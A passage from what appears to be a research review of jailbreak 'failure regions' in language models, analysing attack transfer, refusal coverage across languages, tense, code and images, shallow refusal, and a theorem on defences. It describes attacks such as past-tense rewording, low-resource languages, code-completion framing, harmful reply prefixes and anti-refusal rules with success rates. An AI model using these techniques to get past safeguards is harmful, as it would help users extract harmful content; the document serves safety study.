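Kirch and colleagues' existing data would allow an easy first test. One could check how often the probe scores a successful prompt higher than a failed one from the same held-out attack, instead of counting its correct predictions. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change this ranking. If the probe ranked the pairs correctly much more than half of the time, its poor accuracy would come mainly from a misplaced cut-off, and the attacks would share a signal of success. A result near 50% would favour separate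 mechanisms.

Researchers could run a stronger test by estimating c from all attack families but one, then subtracting either c or the held-out family's own sₖ from the model's activations on that family's successful prompts. The comparison is fair at a cosine of 0.5 because the two vectors are equally long, and a random vector of the same length would serve as a control. If one shared mechanism is responsible for most of the attacks' success, subtracting c should restore refusals and subtracting sₖ should not. If each family has its own mechanism, the reverse should happen.

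The interventions also need harmless requests in the same attack templates as a control, which Ball and colleagues' steering test lacked. If subtracting c made a model refuse those requests too, its refusal of the harmful prompts would be weak evidence of how the attacks had worked.

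## Failure regions that several models share

A developer can repair a failure region alone if it belongs to one model, but if the region comes from data or methods that many developers use, the same prompts may work on many models at once. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that developers rely on overlapping pretraining data, near-identical architectures and shared training recipes, and that current robustness tests cannot distinguish a group of models with the same weaknesses from a diverse group.

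### Five models on one grid

An appendix to *Manifold of Failure* maps five more models on the grid of indirection and authority, with 3,000 queries per search instead of 15,000. It compares the maps by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of cells that two sets have in common divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The second and third columns below are averages over three runs, and the rest give the Jaccard overlaps, which are 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

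| Model | Cells filled (%) | Failing cells | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 3.5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23.5 | 95 | – | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | 85 | 0.55 | – | – | – |
| Haiku 3.5 | 18.6 | 71 | 0.50 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3 | 128 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27.9 | 146 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

These overlaps are far higher than chance would give if every cell were equally easy to fill. Two random sets that each fill a fraction p of the grid have about p² of it in common and together cover about 2p − p². Dividing the first by the second gives an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p), which is about 0.14 for p = 0.24.

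The appendix also reports 28 cells in which all five models failed. If failures were scattered independently over the grid, we would expect fewer than one such cell. Munshi and colleagues conclude that some failures are universal across model families.

#### Why the maps would overlap anyway

The Jaccard figures measure overlap between all the cells that each search filled, including those where the model did not fail. The searches used the same rules for varying prompts, the same model to score them on the two axes, and the same kind of varied seed set, so they would tend to fill the same cells even if the target models had nothing in common. Since about 72% of filled cells were failures, overlap in the filled cells also produces overlap in the failing ones.

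The scoring model seems to favour certain cells. The 12 highest-scoring universal cells listed in the appendix lie in only five of the 25 columns and five of the 25 rows. They include columns 8 and 10 but not 9, columns 13 and 15 but not 14, and rows 18 and 20 but not 19. If the numbering starts at zero, the skipped bins are 0.36–0.40, 0.56–0.60 and 0.76–0.80. These bins contain no multiples of 0.05 below their upper edges, so a scorer that answers in steps of 0.05 would never use them. A real weakness shared by five models would be unlikely to skip these same bins.

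The published counts also leave out 136 of the 625 cells. At least one model failed in 193 cells, and the paper reports that no model failed in 296, which makes 489. Most likely, the 296 are the cells that no search filled, and the missing 136 hold only prompts that scored 0.5 or less. The averages are consistent with this. Counting repeats, the five searches filled about 734 cells, of which about 525 were failures, so the other 209 could include 136 different cells.

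On that reading, the searches together reached 329 cells, and each filled about 45% of them. The overlap expected by chance then rises from 0.14 to 0.29, and it would rise further if some of the 329 cells were easier to reach than others. This may not fully explain an overlap near 0.55, but the excess over chance is much smaller than it first appears.

The pattern across developers also doesn't fit shared training as an explanation. The three Claude models' overlaps with each other average 0.51, slightly below the 0.55 average between a Claude model and Llama or Mistral. If shared training explained the overlaps, the Claude models should overlap more with each other, since they come from one company and presumably have more training in common.

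Munshi and colleagues could get a better baseline from their existing runs by comparing how much the failing cells overlap between two searches of the same model and between searches of different models. Even then, two models can fail in the same cell on prompts about different topics. Testing whether they share a failure requires sending both the same prompt.

### Prompts made for another model

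An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model it was not made for. Xu and colleagues measured this by making prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and sending them to three target models (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). They also report a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. The table gives nine of their 13 attacks. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the average transfer rate divided by the attack's average success rate on the four source models in the main benchmark.

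| Attack | Average transfer ASR (%) | Average of the ratios | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAP | 35.8 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| ReNeLLM | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| ActorBreaker | 30.6 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| PAIR | 28.4 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 22.9 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 11.4 | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.8 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| CipherChat | 3.7 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

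Three attacks have an average ratio above 1, as if their prompts worked better on other models than on the one they were made for. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source model is safer than the target, because a prompt that fails on the source can still succeed on the target. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Claude, so if its Claude prompts worked on 10% of requests to another model, the ratio would be 4, enough to outweigh low ratios from the other sources. When we take the ratio of the average success rates instead, no attack exceeds 1.

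Xu and colleagues attribute the strong transfer of PAP and ReNeLLM to "unaligned" regions that models share in their internal representations. The transfer table can't support this because it contains no internal measurements. They also classify PAP, Flip and CipherChat as needing no feedback from the model under attack, so the prompts should be much the same whichever model is the source. The transfer rates for these three attacks therefore show how weak the targets are against them, not what two models have in common.

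#### Transfer across families in JailBound

Wu and colleagues provide a better test because they optimised every prompt on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, before sending it to others. Success rates ranged from 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B, with 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though filters around the commercial models may have blocked some prompts.

For six open models, the paper also gives the starting prompts' success rate before optimisation. All figures are percentages, and the gain is in percentage points.

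| Target | Starting prompts | Transferred prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 41.2 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7 | 43.9 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1 | 44.4 | 20.3 |
| Yi-6B | 33.8 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4 | 60.6 | 25.2 |

The target's overall weakness accounts for most of the variation in transfer across these six models. The correlation between the success rates of the starting prompts and the transferred attacks is 0.93. Qwen3.5-9B has the highest transfer rate, but it was already the most vulnerable to the starting prompts. Qwen2.5-7B ranks second from the bottom, although it comes from the same family and generation as the source and should rank near the top if shared training were the main cause of transfer. The gains over the starting prompts are all between 20 and 28 points, and the two Qwen models don't stand out.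 These gains are approximate because the two rates may not count exactly the same prompts, and six models is a small sample. Wu and colleagues treat family similarity, model scale and filtering as untested hypotheses.

Success on the source models poorly predicted transfer to other models. Prompts from the "safety-sensitivity" search succeeded less often on their source models than prompts from the "high-value" search, but they transferred better to every target model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety-sensitivity prompts succeeded 52.3% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the high-value prompts.

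### Similar representations

Two models can fail on the same text without having the same failure region in activation space. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) proves this for a simple case. One network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. A second network rotates that representation and adjusts w to compensate, so it gives the same output for every input. Any attack on the input works equally well on both. But an attack that adds a vector δ to the representation changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network has on average only about √(2/(πH)) as much effect on the second, or 1.2% when H is 4,096.

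Gupta and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They optimised lists of numbers that are fed into a model in place of word embeddings, and these attacks mostly failed on other models with the same number of dimensions. Comparing where two models' failures lie in activation space therefore requires a measure that rotation doesn't affect.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured the similarity between 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They recorded each model's activations for 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the Jaccard overlap between their lists of neighbours. They then sent every model 10,329 prompts, made from 313 harmful requests and 33 kinds of jailbreak, and sampled ten replies to each.

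Transfer here is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target model scored higher on the source model than one that fails on the target. A weak target does not by itself raise this figure, because it depends on which prompts succeed, not how many. Transfer was always high between very similar models and ranged from low to high between dissimilar ones. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there are only six of these, including three versions of Llama 70B and two of Qwen. The trend may partly reflect that models from the same family are similar and also share training data. Some kinds of jailbreak also work better than others on nearly every model, which would raise transfer even between unrelated models.

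Their second experiment is more informative because it changed how similar the models were. They trained one model, the student, to imitate the replies of another, the target, to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the student's own refusals to keep it safe. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, the similarity between them rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then transferred better to the target, as they did in two other pairings. The target had not changed, so its weakness can't explain the improvement, and the student never saw the target's refusals. A student trained on a third model's replies would be a useful control, because any further training might change which prompts succeed on the student.

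Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in the models' representations and are not merely cases where safety training fails to generalise. The two explanations seem compatible, because if two models represent inputs similarly, safety training may fail to generalise to the same inputs in both.

Similarity between two models cannot explain why transfer is often stronger in one direction, because the measure is the same both ways. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes on each of four models. Suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B worked better on the less safe Qwen2.5-3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Within each model, a suffix was more likely to work on a new request if it pushed the activation further away from the refusal direction. How similar the new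 request was in meaning to the old one mattered little. The size of the push also helped predict which Llama suffixes worked on Qwen, but too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama to show any pattern.

### Pretraining, safety data or a weak target

A prompt may work on two models because they learned from similar text, because their safety data missed the same kinds of request, or because the second model is easy to break. Each cause should produce a different pattern of failures. If the cause is pretraining, models built on the same base should fail on the same prompts even after different safety training. If it is safety data, models with the same safety data should fail on the same prompts even when their bases differ. If the second model is easy to break, it should fail more often on prompts from any source, and prompts from a related model should work no better than others.

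A target's weakness explains much of the variation between targets, but it can't explain why attacks from some sources work better than others on the same target. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) optimised suffixes on several released models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Suffixes worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they came from. A simple classifier could also predict from the original model's activations which prompts would transfer. However, the original models already had safety training, so the fine-tuned versions inherited both the pretraining and the refusals.

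*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found correlations of around 0.9 between the vulnerability profiles of GPT models, whereas Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than its Llama 2 predecessors. Neither result identifies what caused the similarity or the difference, because a developer may reuse or change its pretraining text, safety data and methods all at once.

To separate the effects of pretraining from those of safety data, researchers need to train several base models on several sets of safety data and compare the resulting models prompt by prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closest to this design, with small models that vary in ancestry, random seed and safety data. It reports an "ancestry gap" of about 0.17 for models with a billion parameters, which suggests that models with a common pretrained ancestor are more alike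 in which prompts break them. Changing the safety data greatly changed the models' overall vulnerability, which averaged 0.49 with one set and 0.25 with the other. The researchers had predicted the opposite direction for this change.

Models trained in the same way do not all break on the same prompts, so the training recipe does not fully determine a model's failure set. Some of each model's failures must depend on chance events in training, and those failures are specific to that model.

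Models can also acquire a common weakness after training, when developers merge several fine-tuned versions of one base model by combining their weights. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that one optimised suffix worked on many merged models from the same base, even when they combined different versions. The suffix was much less effective on the versions themselves, so testing each version before the merge would have missed most of this weakness.

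## What failures show about the coverage of safety fine-tuning

If related models fail on the same prompts, the cause may be a gap in the safety data they were trained on. Some researchers go further and treat failures as showing what that data left out. But "coverage" can mean either the training data or the behaviour that training produces, and a failed refusal is direct evidence only of the behaviour.

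### Two meanings of coverage

Data coverage is the range of inputs that the safety data contains. Refusal coverage is the range of inputs on which the trained model still refuses harmful requests. (RACC's coverage scores measure neither, since they describe a set of test prompts.)

Safety fine-tuning can improve refusals beyond the cases its training data covers. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a set of safety data in dozens of languages. Fine-tuning on it improved safety nearly as much in languages absent from the training set as in those it included.

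The coverage of safety fine-tuning can also be narrower. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful questions written in the past tense. When these refusals made up 2% of the training mix, past-tense versions of new requests still succeeded 24% of the time.

Developers seldom publish their safety data, so outsiders can rarely see what it covers. Studies that compare languages therefore use the amount of public web text in each language as a proxy for safety data coverage. That amount probably affects both how well a model understands a language and how much safety data exists in it. Other papers infer coverage from failures. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of past-tense attacks, states that safety data consists mostly of present-tense examples because people naturally phrase harmful requests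 that way. This is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of examples, and using the attack's success to confirm it would be circular.

### Checking that the model still understands

A good test of refusal coverage puts the same request in two forms, gives each form the same number of tries, and checks that the model understands both. If T(x) is the altered form of a prompt x, two differences matter:

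harm gap = harmful rate on T(x) − harmful rate on x

ability gap = task score on x − task score on T(x)

Refusal has failed to carry over if the harm gap is large and the ability gap is small.

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured both gaps with a code that consistently replaces each letter with another. GPT-4.1 mini at first gave no harmful replies to coded requests, but it also scored zero on coded versions of three ordinary benchmarks, so it had not understood the code. After fine-tuning on coded text, it scored 88% on school mathematics in code, slightly above its 83% in plain text. It gave harmful replies to 74.3% of requests in code and 13.3% in plain text. But a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, which may have taught the model to comply.

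The result for Gemini 3 Flash is easier to interpret because the model learned the code from examples in the prompt, with no further training. Its benchmark scores in the code stayed within about seven points of its plain-text scores, while its rate of harmful responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from zero to 12%. The models still refused many coded requests, although safety data probably contains little text in this code.

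### Language

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in seven languages. Each request named a web page, always in English, that contained help with the harmful task. The model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote its answer. The table gives the percentage of requests for which models fetched the page and, of the answers written after fetching, the percentage that a judge rated harmful. The lower-resource languages are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

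| Models | Fetched, English | Fetched, Chinese and Hindi | Fetched, lower-resource | Harmful, English | Harmful, Chinese and Hindi | Harmful, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| Open, 27–31 billion | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| Closed | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 46.5 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

Every group of models fetched harmful pages more often when the request was not in English. The closed models fetched the page for 39% of harmful requests in English and 73% in Igbo. This was not a general increase in tool use, because they fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages.

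The small open models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, but mainly because they were less able to interpret the requests. When asked to summarise the goal of each request, they did so correctly for 99% of English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in the lower-resource languages. The larger open models and the closed models were correct for 60% to 95% of requests in those languages. In an automated audit of the small models' harmless answers, 70% of the English answers were refusals, compared with 23% of the Lao answers. Most of the other Lao answers were unusable.

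The amount of web text doesn't fully predict where the closed models fail. Their harmful answers increased more in Chinese and Hindi than in the lower-resource languages, which have far less text online. The models had just read a harmful page, so their rates of harmful answers are higher than they would be for a plain request.

The language gap varies by model. Neuwinger and colleagues compared 200 English requests with versions in 60 languages. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% for Olmo-3.1-32B, but fell from 13.0% to 5.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. It stayed below 1% for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, though GPT-OSS-20B also refused 32% of closely matched harmless requests. The translated versions also changed some details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

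The details in a request template affect whether the model answers unsafely. On a second set of requests, at least 60% of all unsafe answers came from templates that produced them with only some of their details. Failures within a language therefore form a patchy region, where the model answers one version of a request unsafely and refuses another.

#### Mixed languages

In *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement*, Cahyono (2026) tested requests that mix several languages in one sentence. Six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters refused every request in plain English. The mixed versions succeeded on 66% to 97% of requests within eight steps, depending on the model and the benchmark. Cahyono concludes that models have never learned to recognise harm in such text and calls safety "an epistemic coverage problem".

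But the attack also rewords the request in vaguer English before translating it. Without this step, its success rate against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench fell from 71.5% to 28%. Language mixing probably has an effect of its own, since random mixing also worked well on several models. Measuring that effect would require comparing the mixed prompts with the vaguer English versions, using the same number of tries for each.

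### Turns and images

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define safety across pairs of inputs with the same meaning. A model is safe for a kind of pair if a safe reply to one member guarantees a safe reply to the other. They tested this by presenting the same 500 harmful instructions as text, as an image of the text, and as several images that each contain part of it. The table gives the attack success rates for the English versions as percentages.

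| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 10 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 13 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 | 72 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 23 | 26 |

These models are old, but the comparison shows how much the form can matter. The three forms do not rank in the same order for all six models. A developer who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text and single images would have found almost nothing wrong.

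For two related kinds of image attack, Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt as a plain English instruction and blocked the prompt if the model refused the rewritten version. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 13% to 17%. So in most of the successful attacks, GPT-4o could work out the request and would have refused it in plain English.

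Attacks succeeded less often with images of Welsh and Tamil text than with images of English text, with success rates of 8.6% and 22.4%. This difference is poor evidence of better refusal because the models correctly understood fewer than 3% of the image instructions in Welsh and Tamil.

Splitting a prompt over several turns had mixed effects. The average attack success rate across all models was 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several. But in the detailed results for five of the models, the average was 37% for one message and 26% for several, so it is unclear which is more dangerous overall. When asked to reply in Welsh, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 58% of prompts sent as one message and 4% of those split over several.

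On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across several messages, and 8.3% worked only as one message. These shares equal 5/12 and 1/12, so they may come from as few as twelve successful attacks. Some attacks would also succeed in one format and fail in the other by chance alone.

#### Long conversations

These experiments split a short request and don't test what happens late in a long conversation. Multi-turn attacks such as ActorBreaker use more turns, but they also change the wording and adapt to the model's replies, so any of these features could explain their success. To isolate the effect of conversation length, a tester could place the same plain request after one, ten or fifty harmless exchanges. The tester could also ask about the earlier exchanges to check whether the model still follows the conversation.

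### Code

*CodeMimicry* attributes failures in code to a "safety generalization lag", in which models have become much better at programming but learned to refuse mainly from ordinary prose. Its attack hides a request in an unfinished program and asks the model to complete the code. It succeeded on 96% of requests across eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with at most five tries per request.

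An ablation on GPT-4o suggests that the code format accounts for only part of this. The full attack succeeded on 90% of requests and the code alone on 36%. Removing only the part of the accompanying instruction that forbids refusals lowered the full attack's rate to 32%. Much of the effect may therefore come from competing objectives.

Success rates also vary widely among other attacks that use code. On Claude Sonnet 4, CodeAttack succeeded on 4% of requests and CodeChameleon on 70%. If refusal did not extend to code, we would expect both to work well, unless the model failed to understand CodeAttack's prompts.

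The number of tries doesn't show how large the region of weakness is, because the attack uses a strong reasoning model to write each prompt, and a skilled attacker can find a small region on the first try. The paper nevertheless interprets the small number of tries as a sign that the weakness forms "a broad and easily accessible region" in the model's representations.

### Tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 57% with one rewrite per request and 88% with the best of 20. With 20 rewrites, the rate was 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% on Llama-3 8B. Under a second judge, the GPT-4o rate was 65% instead of 88%.

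Questions about the future worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more harmful requests in the future tense, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, provide some support for the second hypothesis. In successful attacks, summaries of the reasoning included statements that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. This looks more like a mistaken judgement than a failure to recognise harm.

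Putting a request in the past tense also changes its meaning somewhat. A historian might well ask how people once did something dangerous, and a general answer could be acceptable. The o1 models often gave less specific information than an attacker would want, yet the judges still counted many of these replies as jailbreaks.

### Missing recognition or missing action

A model may answer a harmful request in an unfamiliar form because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse, as with some jailbreaks. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested these explanations on three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful web text, but only 43.9% in those with the least. In the languages with the least web text, they refused about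 10% of harmless requests, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some extent.

Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations for ten well-resourced languages and scored every prompt along it. In most of the other languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore held usable information about harm even in languages where they often failed to refuse. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and prompts in those languages needed a larger addition.

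*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal for most combinations of language and model. The apparent conflict with the preceding paragraph may not be real, because a signal can shrink greatly and still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 and harmless ones 0 in English, but 1 and 0 in Amharic. The signal is 90% smaller, but if the scores vary little, nearly every harmful prompt still ranks above every harmless one.

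Refusal also depends on more than the strength of the harmfulness signal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the refusal direction and the harm direction were almost perpendicular in every layer of Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Aziz and colleagues tried to correct the low-resource failures by adding the harmfulness direction whenever a classifier detected harm. In two thirds of the failures that remained on Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier detected the harm and the direction was added, but the model still answered. On Gemma-2-9B, nearly all the remaining failures occurred because the classifier missed the harm.

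These results count against Cahyono's strong claim that models have never learned to recognise harm in unfamiliar languages. They fit the weaker claim that safety training links recognition to refusal much better in some languages than in others. Different safety data might strengthen that link even if the model already recognises the harm.

### Conflict between helpfulness and refusal

If failures come mainly from gaps in coverage, they should be most common in rare forms of input, even when the request is plain. If they come from a conflict between helpfulness and refusal, they should also occur in well-covered English whenever a prompt pushes the model strongly to comply. Such attacks might work best in English, where models follow instructions best.

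Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent 200 HarmBench requests to six models in ten languages, both without an attack and under two attacks. One attack recasts the request as formal logic, and the other combines rules against refusing with an optimised suffix. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies for English and Telugu.

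| Model | Plain, English | Plain, Telugu | Logic, English | Logic, Telugu | Rules and suffix, English | Rules and suffix, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 61.0 | 54.5 | 15.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 47.5 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 35.5 | 59.5 | 27.5 | 99.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 50.0 | 74.0 | 40.0 | 94.5 | 60.0 |
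| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 49.5 | 66.5 | 27.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 |

The four open models are much safer in English than in Telugu for plain requests, as the coverage explanation predicts, but less safe in English under the logic attack, as the conflict explanation predicts. With rules and a suffix, this reversal holds only for the three smaller open models.

Part of the reversal probably comes from models failing to understand the prompts. The logic attack made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to give an unsafe reply in Telugu than the plain request did, which suggests the model couldn't follow the more complicated prompt. Atil and colleagues had their judge label invalid replies separately, but they report only the unsafe ones. The share of invalid replies in each language would show how much of the reversal happened because the model didn't understand the prompt.

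Still, the high English rates show that broad coverage of a language doesn't protect a model from attacks in that language. Adding Telugu safety data might reduce failures on plain Telugu requests, but it probably wouldn't make the model resist attacks that forbid it to refuse.

### Refusal that depends on the first few tokens

A third explanation looks at the reply instead of the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model writes. The chance of a particular harmful reply is a product:

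P(harmful reply) = P(its first tokens) × P(the rest, given those tokens).

Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first factor. If anything then gets the model past an initial refusal, the second factor may be almost as high as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers before and after chat and safety training. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The researchers also supplied the opening words of some replies. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but starting its replies with a refusal reduced this to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. In the safety-trained chat version, starting replies with five tokens of a harmful answer led to harmful replies 42% of the time.

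They then trained the chat model on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and turns into a refusal. The five-token attack now worked 2.8% of the time. The success rate of optimised suffixes, which attackers usually tune to produce an agreeable opening, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. This is good evidence that shallow refusal contributes to both kinds of failure, although many suffixes still worked.

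On this explanation, prompts that look nothing alike could belong to the same failure region because they lead to the same opening. It fits attacks that dictate the first words of a reply, and it helps explain why repeated sampling works, since one compliant opening may be enough. But it doesn't explain why a past-tense question or a request in Igbo makes a refusal less likely to begin. Poor coverage could explain why the model starts to comply in those cases, while shallow refusal explains why it doesn't stop later.

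Models may have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of replies. Activations at the marker separated harmful from harmless replies, more clearly the further into the reply it was inserted. The evidence that refusal is shallow in current models is weaker. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallow refusal as a known property of today's models, but cites Qi and colleagues, who measured it in Llama-2 and Gemma.

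### What a failure region implies about missing data

A failure is evidence of missing data only if failures are more likely without the data than with it. In terms of odds,

odds of missing data after a failure = prior odds × P(failure | data missing) / P(failure | data present).

Suppose a form of request fails 80% of the time when the safety data omits it and 40% of the time when the data includes it. A failure then only doubles the odds that the data omits that form. If the attack also forbids refusals or dictates the opening of the reply, the two failure rates may be almost equal, and a failure is then hardly any evidence about whether the data includes the form.

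Failures on plain requests are more informative. If a model refuses a request in English but understands and answers the same request in Igbo, its refusals don't reliably extend to Igbo. We can't tell from this alone whether the safety data contained no Igbo, too little, or the wrong kind.

Even when added training examples stop an attack, the model may not have learned the specific form it was missing. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, raising past-tense refusals to 5% of the training data reduced the attack success rate to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. The model may have become more likely to refuse in general.

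The repair also doesn't have to use the form that failed, since Neuwinger and colleagues found gains in unseen languages. The choice of training languages still seems to matter, because *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training only on well-resourced languages worked less well than including others too. Developers may therefore need a varied sample of languages more than examples in every language.

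A form without failures is equally ambiguous. The model may have learned directly to refuse harmful requests in that form, extended refusal from other forms, misunderstood the requests, or learned to refuse anything in that form. In one test by Broomfield and colleagues, Claude Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual image formats. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to equivalent versions of a request, and the gap between known and new attacks. These measures would describe refusal coverage much better than a single success rate, but they wouldn't reveal the training data.

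To measure the effect of missing data directly, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same safety data, but for some copies replace all examples of one form of prompt with an equal number of others. Each version would need several random seeds, since models trained the same way can fail on different prompts. Failures on that form would show a gap in coverage if they occurred only in the copies trained without it, but would need another explanation if they occurred in all the copies.

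## What defences do to failure regions

A developer who knows of a failure region can rewrite prompts before the model reads them, retrain the model, or add a classifier that blocks the prompt or the reply. Bhatt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, rewriting cannot make every prompt safe, and Munshi and colleagues conclude that failure regions survive such defences. But the proof's conditions exclude many real defences, and one defence removed about 70% of the failing cells in the experiment offered as confirmation.

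### The Defense Trilemma

The theorem, published in April 2026, treats a defence as a function D that replaces each prompt x with another prompt D(x), which the model then answers. The harm score f is continuous, so a small change in the prompt causes only a small change in the score. The theorem also needs three conditions:

- D is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- D leaves every safe prompt, meaning one with f(x) < τ, unchanged.
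- The space of prompts is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and it contains both safe and failing prompts.

No such D can bring the score of every prompt below τ. The proof takes three steps:

1. Because the space is connected and only part of it is safe, there is a point z that is not safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it.
2. The score at z is exactly τ. It can't be lower, since z is not safe, and it can't be higher, since f is continuous and the safe prompts nearby all score below τ.
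3. D leaves those nearby prompts where they are. Since D is continuous, it must leave z where it is too, so z still scores τ after the defence.

Adding limits on how fast f and D can change extends the result to the neighbourhood of z. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that D moves two prompts at most K times as far apart as they were. Then for any prompt x,

dist(D(x), z) = dist(D(x), D(z)) ≤ K · dist(x, z),

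|f(D(x)) − τ| = |f(D(x)) − f(z)| ≤ L · dist(D(x), z) ≤ LK · dist(x, z),

and therefore

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK · dist(x, z).

A prompt close to z can't end up far below the threshold. The proof checker Lean has verified the proofs, so the remaining question is whether their conditions hold for language models.

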